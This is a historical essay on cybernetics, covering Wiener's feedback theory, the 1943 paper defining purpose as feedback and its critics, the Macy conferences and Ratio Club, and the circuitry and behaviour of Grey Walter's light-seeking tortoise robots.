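# Cybernetics, Grey Walter's tortoises and early robots: what simple machines led people to expect of artificial minds, 1940s to 1990s

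## The machines, the people and the question

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word in 1947, from the Greek for a steersman, and used it as the title of a book in 1948. Between the 1940s and the 1990s, people in this field, and in the robotics that later revived its ideas, built simple machines that steered, searched, adapted and learned. The best known are the tortoises, small wheeled robots that the British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built from about 1948 and that steered themselves towards a light. These machines had few parts by later standards, but they looked alive, and their makers and audiences drew conclusions from them about what a mind is and what sort of artificial minds were coming.

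### Feedback

Nearly all of these machines depend on feedback, which Wiener explained in *Cybernetics* (1948) using a house thermostat. If the house is colder than the chosen temperature, the thermostat opens a damper or sends more oil to the burner, and if the house is warmer, it cuts the supply. This is negative feedback, in which a device measures the distance from a goal and uses the measurement to reduce that distance. A machine that corrects its own action in this way is a servomechanism. Examples include a target-seeking torpedo and a ship's steering engine, which turns the rudder until its angle matches the wheel's.

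Engineers used feedback long before they had a theory of it. James Watt fitted a governor to the steam engine in the late 1780s. Its two balls swing outwards and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up, then drop and open the valve as the engine slows. James Clerk Maxwell published the mathematics in 1868. Even so, one trade after another had to rediscover the principle, as the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts recalled in their survey, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*.

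What an engineer gains from it shows in a line of algebra from Wiener's book. Let X be the command, let the motor multiply whatever it receives by A, and subtract a fraction λ of the motor's output from the command before it reaches the motor. Then

output = A·X / (1 + λA).

If A = 100 and λ = 0.1, the output is about 9.1 times the command. If the motor then loses half its strength, so that A = 50, the output falls only to about 8.3 times the command. The feedback compensates for most of the loss, which is why a machine built this way keeps to its goal under a changing load.

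Positive feedback is a loop in which a signal returns to its source and strengthens itself. For example, a loudspeaker howls when a microphone is too close because the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker sends it round again. The gain is the size of the returning signal relative to the signal that set out. If the gain is below one, each round is fainter and the sound dies away. McCulloch and Pitts explained that a signal with a gain above one grows until either the system destroys itself or the gain drops to one at some greater size and the oscillation continues there. The loudspeaker's howl is a steady oscillation of this second kind.

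Delay can turn negative feedback into positive feedback. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the persistent problem with negative feedbacks is that "they cease to be negative". If the radiators stay hot long after the thermostat has cut the fuel, the house gets hotter than its setting, and if they are slow to warm again, it then gets colder than its setting. A correction that arrives late enough pushes in the wrong direction. In the formula, the delay has reversed the sign of the returning signal. When λA reaches −1, the denominator is zero and the machine swings back and forth without any command.

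McCulloch and Pitts used the term "appetitive" for feedback loops that run partly through the world outside the system, though they admitted that their classification was a bit arbitrary. A robot has such a loop when its motors move it, the movement changes the light that reaches its eye, and the light changes what the motors do.

### Tubes, relays and photocells

The earliest of these machines had no computer or program, only the sort of parts used in radios. A photocell passes more current the more light falls on it, so it can serve as a crude eye, but the current is far too weak to run a motor. A vacuum tube (a "valve" in Britain) amplifies the signal. Current flows between two electrodes in an evacuated bulb, and a small voltage on another electrode, the grid, controls how much gets through, so a faint signal can control a strong one. A relay is a switch with a coil of wire beside it.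 When enough current runs through the coil, it acts as a magnet and pulls the switch over. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) describes how these parts worked together in the tortoises. Light on the photocell alters the current in the tubes, the tubes feed the relay coils, and the relays switch power between a driving motor and a steering motor.

The same parts encouraged a comparison with the brain, because a nerve cell either fires or does not, just as a switch is either open or closed. In 1943 Wiener showed Pitts some modern vacuum tubes and told him they were ideal for building, in metal, the networks of nerve cells that Pitts had been working out on paper. But a tube can also pass any amount of current between off and fully on, so it resembles Pitts's all-or-nothing nerve cell only where the designer uses it as a switch.

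### War work and Kenneth Craik

Much of this thinking came out of the Second World War. By 1940 an aeroplane flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at it, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be. In the United States, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on apparatus to predict a plane's curving path from its earlier course. They had to describe the gunner and the pilot mathematically too, since both were parts of the system. By Wiener's account, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building the apparatus. But the two men concluded from the work that feedback is central to voluntary action, and in 1943 they published a paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that defined purpose in terms of feedback.

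The British war effort had little use for biology. Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club* (2008), describe how most biologists instead took some training in electronics and went to work on radar and communications. They began to see a radar set as an artificial sense organ, and the mathematics of picking a signal out of noise as a way to study the eye. The physicist Donald MacKay designed what he called artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors. The neurologist John Bates and the psychologist William Hick studied how gunners follow a target by eye.

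Bates and Hick worked on this with Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist whose short book *The Nature of Explanation* appeared in 1943. Craik argued that the power to predict events is not unique to minds. He described the mind as a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of reality, tries out alternatives on them, and so reacts to situations before they arise. He saw no reason in principle why a man-made device could not also recognise and remember. Craik died in a cycling accident on the last day of the war in Europe, aged 31.

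Craik's influence went in directions that later came into conflict. Walter traced the first notion of the tortoises to a wartime talk with Craik, who had come to him for help analysing the aiming errors of air gunners. Both men were thinking about goal-seeking missiles and scanning devices, and Walter eventually combined the two ideas in a machine that holds no model of its surroundings. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote to Craik in 1944 to urge a more exact word than "model", and proposed the mathematicians' "isomorphism", a one-to-one match of structure. According to Husbands and Holland, the founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s did take up Craik's small-scale models to a degree, with the digital computer as the place to build them.

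### The Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

In the United States, cybernetics took shape at ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored between March 1946 and April 1953. McCulloch chaired them, and mathematicians and engineers met there with physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series, the first meeting was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the group adopted Wiener's word "cybernetics" only in 1949, at the sixth. The members argued repeatedly over whether the brain works digitally, by all-or-nothing signals, or in continuous quantities. The physiologist Ralph Gerard had pressed that question from the start. At the seventh meeting, in 1950, he also complained of inflated claims and unwelcome publicity, as *Time* and other magazines had begun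 to present the group as leading a fusion of man and machine. When McCulloch was asked to write up the consensus at the end, he could report little more than that the members had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

Surprisingly few of the discussions were about robots. The Society reproduces a tally by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in which robots were the subject of at most five of more than fifty discussions.

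The British counterpart was a dining club called the Ratio Club, after the Latin word for reasoning. Bates proposed it in a letter to Walter in July 1949, and it first met on 14 September in a basement room of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London. Members drank beer, listened to a speaker and then argued. Bates barred professors so that seniority would not influence the discussion, and members who became professors were supposed to resign. The club had 21 members. Ashby and Walter belonged from the start. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, joined just after the first meeting, and his wartime code-breaking colleague I. J. Good was the last to join. Turing spoke on "Educating a Digital Computer" and MacKay on the "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines". The club met regularly until 1955 and held a reunion in 1958.

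Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the two groups differed because the British wanted to build working machines. Holland and Husbands (2011), in *The origins of British cybernetics*, stress the club's focus on biology and the brain. They add that its ideas spread through its members' careers, while those of the later Macy meetings spread through published transcripts.

### How independent the British were

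Bates wanted only people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". In a 1952 draft article he went further, writing that British workers would acknowledge no particular debt to Wiener because biologists who had met engineers during the war already knew these ideas. Walter had been ruder in a letter to the physiologist Lord Adrian in June 1947. Writing the day after Wiener called on him in Bristol, he said the Americans were thinking along the same lines as Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour".

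These quotations are only moderate evidence. Walter had met Wiener in America the winter before. Bates had some national pride at stake, and he immediately bent his own rule by inviting the engineer John Westcott, who had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory. Husbands and Holland, who are sympathetic, call the rule "slightly gung-ho". They also point out that some of the more mathematical British workers would have been using Wiener's methods from wartime reports. Those workers would have had his ideas before his book appeared, but hardly independently of him.

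Ashby published a theory of adaptive mechanisms in 1940, three years before Wiener's paper with Rosenblueth and Bigelow. He used the term "functional circuit", and Asaro reports that he only later recognised this as the same thing as feedback. Craik's book came out in 1943. British work also influenced the Americans. McCulloch said that he and Pitts found the right approach to their model of the nervous system only after reading Turing's 1936 paper. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) concludes that the British and American work was "largely independent" in the early years, with steady contact afterwards. That seems right for the central idea, that circular mechanisms can explain adaptive behaviour in both animals and machines. It is less convincing for the statistical theory of prediction, where Wiener's priority is hard to dispute.

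Williams (2024), in *A serendipity of mavericks*, concludes that the club was only one part of British cybernetics, and not the most significant part.

### The machines by date

- 1948: Ashby builds the homeostat, four linked electrical units that alter their own settings until the whole is stable. Asaro dates it a year earlier.
- 1948–1949: Walter builds the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, and by December 1949 is showing them to the press.
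- 1950: Walter builds CORA, a circuit that imitates a conditioned reflex, the response an animal comes to give to a neutral signal that has repeatedly preceded a natural trigger.
- Late 1950s: Frank Rosenblatt develops the perceptron, an early network of simple units that learns from examples, and Arthur Samuel publishes a program that learns to play draughts.
- 1984: Valentino Braitenberg publishes *Vehicles*, a book of imaginary machines with a few sensors wired to their motors.
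- 1986 to the 1990s: Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a layered control system for mobile robots, and his laboratory goes on to build robots that walk on six legs.

The quarter-century gap in the middle was the period of symbolic AI, which treats thinking as a program's manipulation of stored symbols. Boden recounts in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that professional scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for most of that time.

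### The dispute

In the same week as the Ratio Club's first dinner, McCulloch gave a paper at a medical symposium in London. Frederick Golla, who directed the institute where Walter worked, objected that living beings can "objectify themselves", which no mechanical thing could ever do. McCulloch answered that he had already shown that machines have ideas and purposes, and that it would not be hard to design one with knowledge of its own thinking.

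What does a machine that behaves like an animal show about minds, and what should people who have watched it expect to come next? It is not obvious what a machine would have to do to settle these questions. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow held that purpose is a matter of negative feedback, so a torpedo that corrects its course towards a ship has a purpose. Walter, and later Braitenberg, held that a few suitably connected parts are enough to produce lifelike behaviour. Ashby and Good expected learning machines to surpass their makers. The founders of symbolic AI regarded the mind as a program and the body that carried it as secondary. Brooks thought they had this backwards and that intelligence needs a body acting in the world.

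## Purpose defined as feedback: Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow

In January 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that a torpedo can have a purpose, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page essay in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. They wanted to rescue teleology, or explanation by ends, as when someone says that a cat runs in order to catch a mouse. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. They thought negative feedback removed the difficulty, since a torpedo steers by the present gap between its position and its target's. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, regards the extension of feedback from engineering to animals and people as the founding move of the field.

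### The predictor

Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor, the wartime project behind the essay, had to predict where a plane would be about twenty seconds later, roughly the time a shell took to reach it. Their first design was an electrical network that did well on straight stretches but overshot wildly whenever the plane turned. They then turned to statistics, as Mindell (1996) describes in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*. Their new method multiplied each of the plane's positions over the last ten seconds by a weight and added the results. Wiener chose the weights that gave the smallest average squared error on a recorded flight.

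To get data resembling real flight in the laboratory, Bigelow built an apparatus that used two spots of light. Clockwork moved one across a wall, and a person chased it with the other, using a deliberately awkward control. The engineer George Stibitz tried it in July 1942 and said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who supervised the work for the government, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

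Two recorded flights suggested the answer. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, compared his method with a much simpler one, which draws a line from the plane's position ten seconds ago through its position now and extends it:

position in 20 seconds = 3 × (position now) − 2 × (position 10 seconds ago).

If a burst within 40 yards counts as a hit, Wiener's method scored 43 hits on the flight used to set its weights, against 41 for the straight-line method. On the other flight it lost, 48 to 53. In January 1943 he reported that a fuller version had scored 72 hits over the two flights, against 77 for the straight-line method. Wiener knew that squared error was a poor measure for gunnery, because it treats a miss by a mile as far worse than a miss by a hundred yards, though both waste the shell. But he attributed the poor results mostly to the pilot's ability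 to change course while the shell was in the air. The project ended that January, having cost just over $30,000.

*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) discusses how the enemy pilot's invisibility helped turn this work into a theory of purpose. The gunners could observe only the plane's motion, so Wiener treated pilot and plane as one self-correcting mechanism, and then treated the gunner on his own side the same way. This was a sensible way to set up the problem, but it is weak support for a theory of pilots, since the predictor failed mainly because it could not foresee what pilots would do.

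Wiener was not the only one to think this way. In May 1941 the engineer Harold Hazen had written to Weaver that they should study "the human being as a servo", meaning a servomechanism, and the government was soon paying psychologists to do so. Mindell concludes that Wiener expressed in an inspired way a pattern already present in control engineering, which seems fair.

### The classification

In their 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues propose to study any object, living or not, by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (outside events that change it). They call this the behaviouristic approach and distinguish it from functional analysis, which studies the object's internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, admit that this is too broad to be useful, and begin dividing behaviour into narrower classes.

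They first divide behaviour into active, where the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive, where it does not. A thrown stone is passive. A less obvious example is a soaring bird, which only controls energy supplied by the air.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divide active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend the concept by pointing to voluntary action, which is odd because they have just undertaken to ignore the inside of the object. When someone decides to drink a glass of water, they argue, the person selects the purpose and the muscles follow. They call this "a physiological fact", not a matter of interpretation.

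Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow think only some machines are purposeful. People design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful because pursuing a goal is part of how it works.

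Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback while it is going on. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. Similarly, an engineer can aim a machine at a lamp even if the machine cannot sense light. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, receives signals from its target throughout and corrects its course. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use the word "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

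The paper is not quite consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. The authors write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but in the same paragraph they give the snake's strike as an example of purposeful behaviour without it. They probably meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog before it strikes, though not during the strike. But a signal that comes only beforehand cannot correct the strike, so on this reading feedback is necessary for teleology but not for purpose.

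Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it, which is a tropism, an automatic movement towards or away from a stimulus. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The authors call this first-order prediction, because the cat has only one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it gets information about location from the scent but none about time.

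Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guess that the nervous system of a rat or a dog cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They offer no experimental evidence for this.

### The glass of water

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener recalled how he and Bigelow predicted a medical condition that supported their case before they knew it existed. To pick up a pencil, a person needs continual feedback about how far the hand still has to go. With too little feedback, as when syphilis of the spinal cord destroys the sense of where the limbs are, the patient cannot pick up the pencil without watching the hand. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was also a condition in which a patient overshoots the pencil and the hand goes into an uncontrollable oscillation. He answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor,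 which often went with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious fault at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings wider and wider until the water spills.

Simple arithmetic shows why a correction can do this. Suppose a hand is 10 cm to one side of where it should be, and at each step the nervous system moves it back by *g* times the error. Each new error is then (1 − *g*) times the old one, and a negative error means the hand is on the other side.

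| Correction at each step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the error | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 times the error | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times the error | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.8 | 50.6 |
| 1.5 times the error, one step late | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 |

With *g* at 0.5 the hand closes in smoothly, and at 1.5 it overshoots each time but still settles. Above 2, every correction leaves a bigger error than the one it was meant to remove. The last row uses the error from one step earlier, assuming the hand had already been 10 cm out for a step. With this delay, a gain of 1.5 makes the errors grow instead of settling, and the fifth is 36 cm. Rosenblueth and colleagues described such a loop as inadequately damped, meaning that it does too little to absorb the overshoot. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback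 in purposeful movement.

### The moth and the bedbug

Wiener's group later built a machine to show the effect. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) describes a small three-wheeled cart that Henry Singleton built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after Wiener discussed the idea with the engineer J. B. Wiesner. A motor drove the rear axle, and a tiller turned the front wheel. Two photocells faced forward, one to the left and one to the right, and a circuit took the difference between their outputs. This difference passed through an adjustable amplifier to a motor that set the tiller's target angle. A second adjustable amplifier drove another motor, which turned the tiller until it reached that angle. The group called the cart the Moth when it was connected to steer towards a light, and the Bedbug when the connection was reversed so that it steered away.

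The cart therefore had two feedback loops. One passed through the outside world, like the loops that McCulloch and Pitts called appetitive. When the operators turned up the amplifier in this loop, the cart headed for the light in ever wider swings, like the hand with the glass. The other loop was inside the steering gear and held the tiller at its set angle. When they turned up the amplifier in that loop, the tiller shook in the dark and steadied once there was a light to steer by.

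Wiener compared this shaking to Parkinson's disease, in which the hands tremble at rest and grow steadier during a deliberate movement. He noted that someone in the early stages can even be a successful eye surgeon. He thought that a separate "postural" feedback keeps the rest of the body braced while a limb moves, and that it causes a tremor when its gain is too high. The feedback that guides a deliberate movement works against the postural feedback and lowers its gain.

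The US Army Medical Corps photographed the cart to compare it with real patients when training neurologists. The cart is weak evidence for the theory, because Singleton built it to behave as the theory required. It shows that overloaded feedback can produce both tremors, but not that it does so in people.

Later experimenters tested this by giving the limb a sudden push, which ought to reset the tremor's rhythm if the tremor travels round a loop that includes the limb. In monkeys with part of the cerebellar system cooled, a push partly reset the tremor. In a patient with Parkinson's disease it had almost no effect on the timing, which suggests that the oscillation arises inside the brain. Neurologists now also attribute cerebellar tremor, at least in part, to faults in the commands that the brain prepares before a movement begins. Wiener and his colleagues were therefore partly right about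 the glass of water, but too quick to treat feedback as the cerebellum's main function.

### What the authors claimed

Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed that the same method of study applies to machines and living things, however complex the behaviour. They wrote that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, and that no difference in kind had appeared "so far". They left open whether such a difference might appear later, and whether the methods should then diverge.

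They also described how animals and machines differ inside. A nerve fibre carries at most about a thousand impulses a second, while electrical apparatus easily reaches a million. Animals compensate by using many cells at once. The human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, whereas a television set builds up its picture one point at a time. An engineer would build a robot that behaved roughly like an animal from metal and vacuum tubes. It could be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary".

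Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow never write in the essay that machines think, feel or know what they are doing. McCulloch's boast in 1949 that machines have ideas goes well beyond it. Hans Jonas later objected that a servomechanism has no concerns of its own, but they had not claimed that it did. Wiener himself became bolder. Najafi and Galison recount that in November 1944 the psychologist Edwin Boring asked him whether other mental categories could be treated the same way. Wiener asked for a list, and Boring gave him fourteen categories.

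### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that even a perfectly still object "behaves" under the 1943 definition if other things are moving around it. His further examples, which Najafi and Galison relate, concern the definition of purpose. A clock runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. A brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Someone fixes a lead weight to the rim of a roulette wheel, and certain numbers begin to come up more often. Taylor's objection was that each of these reaches a definite final relation to some other object or event, so the definition would count them all as purposeful when none of them is.

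The 1943 essay has better answers than Taylor allowed. It counts only active behaviour as purposeful, and the brick and the roulette wheel are passive, since gravity moves the brick and the croupier's hand moves the wheel. The clock is a harder case because it runs on energy stored in its own spring. But nothing about midnight affected how it ran. If the spring had been a little weaker, the clock would have stopped at ten and no part of it would have corrected the error, whereas a torpedo that drifts off course does correct itself.

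Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year and partly abandoned this defence. According to Najafi and Galison, the pair made no apology for calling the crooked roulette wheel purposeful, and insisted only that it was passive while torpedoes and predictors are active. Counting passive things as purposeful widens the category to almost anything that reliably ends up somewhere, and Taylor is right that the word then means little. Taylor's objection does not apply to the narrower claim about behaviour under negative feedback.

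They also asked their readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road, evidently to run him down. They thought no one would analyse the car's behaviour differently if artificial sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver. From the man's point of view they are plainly right, since he has to get out of the way in either case.

But a driver might have mistaken him for somebody else, or might stop if he shouted his name. A behaviourist can reply that these differences would show up in behaviour too, given enough varied encounters. That is true, so a single chase reveals very little about what sort of purpose is behind it. Taylor himself thought that purposive behaviour requires a desire and a belief that the behaviour will help to satisfy it, though he allowed that both might be tacit. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by purpose, but it makes it much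 harder to say whether a frog has a purpose.

### Goals that do not exist

The exchange also raised a problem that the 1943 wording cannot handle, which is that people pursue things that do not exist. In the essay, a goal is a relation to another object or event, and feedback works by signals from the goal. Someone digging for treasure that nobody buried receives no signals from it, yet the digging is fully purposeful.

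A thermostat helps explain how a system can have a goal that does not exist outside it. If a thermostat is set to 25 degrees in a house whose furnace can only reach 18, the furnace will run all winter and the house will never reach 25. The thermostat responds to its own setting, so it needs no signal from the 25 degrees. A goal that does not exist outside the system is less puzzling if it is a setting inside the system, though a thermostat's setting is still very different from a belief in treasure. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the psychologist William Powers (1978) made a related complaint about his own profession. He listed four blunders that had delayed the use of control theory in psychology, including the failure to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system.

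This repair creates a problem, because an outside observer cannot always tell from a machine's behaviour what goal it has been set. Suppose a torpedo steers by the sound of propellers, and the crew of the target ship tow a noisemaker behind them. The torpedo heads for the noisemaker. Anyone who had watched earlier torpedoes sink ships would have thought the ship was the goal, and so, in a sense, did the people who fired it. Wiener's 1960 warning about learning machines also concerns this gap between the goal built into a machine and the goal its owners have in mind. The objection about missing goals therefore succeeds against the essay's behaviourism but leaves its account of feedback largely intact.

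### What counts as feedback

That account has its own weakness, because the concept of feedback is less clear than it looks. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics had attacked the behaviourism and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively. Taylor restated it as a case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose what it is doing. A marble in a bowl fits that description. If you push it up the side, the slope pushes it back towards the bottom, and the push gets stronger the further the marble has gone, at least near the bottom of a round bowl.

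Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could dismiss the marble as passive, but a clockwork car running along a V-shaped gutter is harder to dismiss, because it supplies its own energy and returns to the middle whenever it strays. From a distance, its path might look much like that of the Moth heading for a lamp. Moving the gutter changes the car's course, just as moving the lamp changes the Moth's. But the Moth has a part that measures the error and a motor that acts on the measurement, while the car has only the walls of the gutter. An observer who studies only inputs and outputs, as the 1943 essay recommends, could watch both for a long time without discovering this difference.

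## Grey Walter's tortoises: how they worked and what the record shows

Walter built the tortoises to test his guess that the brain's abilities depend less on how many units it has than on "the richness of their interconnexion", as he put it in *The Living Brain* (1953). He recorded the brain's electrical rhythms at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, and he saw no practical way to build a model with anything like the brain's ten thousand million cells, because it would have been too big and expensive and used too much power. But if he was right about the connections, even two or three connected units ought to behave in a surprisingly varied way, and his laboratory could easily build a model that small.

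### Counting connections

Walter started with an imaginary animal that has only two brain cells, A and B. Activity in A produces one type of behaviour, a, and activity in B produces another, b. Holland quotes the seven cases that Walter distinguished:

| The two cells | The animal's behaviour |
|---|---|
| neither is active | none |
| A is active | a |
| B is active | b |
| both are active, independently | a and b mixed together |
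| A drives B | b, under the control of A |
| B drives A | a, under the control of B |
| each drives the other | a and b in alternation |

An observer can recognise the first four cases by watching. Walter wrote that recognising the last three requires operating on the system, "dissecting out the arrows" that run between the cells. By his reasoning, the input-and-output method of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would not reveal the connections he was interested in.

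The number of possible connections grows very fast. Among 1,000 cells there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible links, if a cell may also drive itself, and each link is either present or absent. The number of wiring patterns is therefore

2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030,

which matches Walter's figure of about 10^300,000. He thought this was enough responses for any conceivable individual, even if many millions of the patterns turned out to be lethal or useless. He could have afforded to lose far more than that. If only one pattern in a million million were any good, the exponent would fall by just 12. Many patterns also differ only in how the cells are numbered, but treating those as the same still leaves more than 10^298,000.

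Walter assumes, without good support, that each wiring pattern can produce a different response. His own smallest case does not work that way. Two cells that cannot drive themselves have only four wiring patterns (no link, a link in either direction, or both), and he got seven cases because unconnected cells can be active or inactive in four ways. With 1,000 cells, a great many wirings might behave identically, so the number of machines someone could build is little guide to how many would behave differently.

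### Building Elmer and Elsie

Walter built the first two tortoises at home with help from his wife and colleague, Vivian. He named them Elmer and Elsie, from "electromechanical robots, light-sensitive with internal and external stability". He also gave them a mock-biological species name, *Machina speculatrix*, because they explored.

Some accounts date the tortoises too early. In February 1948 the *Daily Express* reported that Walter had built a tortoise that recognised voices and liked women. *M. speculatrix*, a page on Reuben Hoggett's website Cybernetic Zoo, reproduces this story and one from the next day, in which Walter said he was planning a tortoise but had not yet made one. In May he still had not found the time. In December 1949 the *Express* reported that Elmer was more than a year old, so Elmer was built in the second half of 1948.

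Holland relies partly on the memory of Walter's son Nicolas, who was certain that his father mentioned no robots when they discussed his work in the spring of 1948. The newspapers show that Walter already had the plan by then, though not the machine. Another of Hoggett's pages, *1948*, cites a supplier's memo from March 1948 containing a request for the "tortoise female", and suggests that Walter built Elsie that year too. But the memo does not show when he finished Elsie.

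The tortoise is a tricycle whose front wheel both drives and steers. One motor drives the wheel, and another rotates the whole front assembly about a vertical axis, continuously in one direction. The photocell is fixed to the top of the steering spindle, so it always faces the way the wheel is pulling, and a shroud admits light only from the front. When both motors run, the tortoise moves forward in a series of loops while the photocell sweeps round the room.

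A plastic shell hangs over all this from a rubber mount. A stick sits inside a ring under the shell. When a bump or a steep slope shifts the shell, the stick touches the ring and closes a switch. Walter added a headlamp, a torch bulb at the front, to show him when the steering motor was running.

In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) warned amateurs that the mechanics would probably give them more trouble than the electrics. He had taken gears for the first model from old clocks and gas meters. The originals were unreliable and needed frequent attention, according to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, compiled by Holland.

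### Two tubes and two relays

Each relay sends power to the steering motor when it is open and to the driving motor when it is closed. Power from relay 1 first passes through the headlamp and a resistor, which cut it by about half, while power from relay 2 goes directly to the motor.

The photocell controls the first vacuum tube, and the first tube controls the second. In the dark, the first tube carries its full current and holds relay 1 closed, while the second carries very little and leaves relay 2 open. Moderate light reduces the current in the first tube too little to open relay 1, but the second tube amplifies the change enough to close relay 2. Bright light reduces the current in the first tube enough to open relay 1, while relay 2 stays closed. The machine has two light thresholds because one relay responds after one stage of amplification and the other after two.

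Walter labelled each resulting behaviour pattern with a letter in typed notes from about 1960. Holland found the notes in the Burden archive and published them in full. The relay positions below follow *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an online guide to the circuit.

| Pattern | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Headlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: exploring in the dark | closed | open | half power | full power | on |
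| P: approaching a moderate light | closed | closed | full power | off | off |
| N: veering from a bright light | open | closed | full power | half power | on |
| O: in contact with an obstacle | alternates | alternates | half, then full | full, then half | on |

In pattern O, the switch under the shell connects the second tube's output back to the first tube's input. This positive feedback makes the circuit oscillate about once a second, so the motors alternate between their settings for darkness and for dazzle. Walter chose the components so that the tortoise would spend about a third of the time steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard and steering gently.

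This is the machine's best support for Walter's hypothesis. Before the bump, one tube drives the other, as in the fifth case on his list. The bump adds a link in the opposite direction but no new cells. This turns the circuit into the seventh case, and the behaviour begins to alternate, as the list predicts.

Walter counted two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors, but his count of "two cells" leaves out important parts of the circuit. The relays control which motor gets the power, and a capacitor sets the rhythm of the oscillation. Including these parts makes the result less striking, though the total is still small for a machine with four patterns of behaviour.

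Hardly anyone could have checked this at the time. Walter's 1950 article in *Scientific American* described the electronics only very briefly, and Holland thinks it would have been practically impossible to work out from the published sources how the tortoise produced each behaviour.

### From the dark to the lamp

In Walter's own example, a tortoise starts in a dark corner, across the room from a lamp just bright enough to close relay 2 from four feet away. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so the lamp is four times as bright at two feet as at four feet, and sixteen times as bright at one foot. Walter did not give a figure for relay 1, but we can assume that it opens at sixteen times the brightness that closes relay 2.

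The tortoise starts by looping around at half speed. When it comes within about four feet of the lamp, the photocell sweeps across the light and relay 2 closes for a moment. The steering stops, the driving motor goes to full power, and the tortoise lunges towards the lamp. The effect then dies away and scanning starts again, because a capacitor between the two tubes passes sudden changes much more strongly than steady signals. A direct connection also passes larger signals without decay, so each lunge lasts longer as the tortoise gets closer. Eventually relay 2 stays closed for as long as the photocell faces the lamp.

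The tortoise still approaches the light clumsily. The steering stops at whatever angle the wheel had when the light reached the photocell, and unless the wheel is pointing straight ahead, the tortoise drifts to one side and loses the light. The photocell may then have to make nearly a complete turn before it faces the light again. Each time, though, the tortoise sets off a little better aligned than before. This is negative feedback, but cruder than in Wiener's Moth. The Moth's two photocells registered which side the light was on and roughly how far off course the cart was, while the tortoise's circuit registers only whether there is enough light in front of its photocell.

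If the tortoise runs into a chair leg two feet from the lamp, its shell shifts, and it butts, turns and recoils until it is clear. The lamp cannot attract it during this time because the two tubes are feeding each other and no longer amplify the photocell's signal. When the shell swings back, the circuit goes through one more oscillation before it responds to light again, which gives the tortoise a bit more room. It pushes lightweight obstacles out of the way, and Walter wrote in his notes that after a while it "sometimes seems to arrange them neatly against the wall", although no part of the circuit is for arranging objects.

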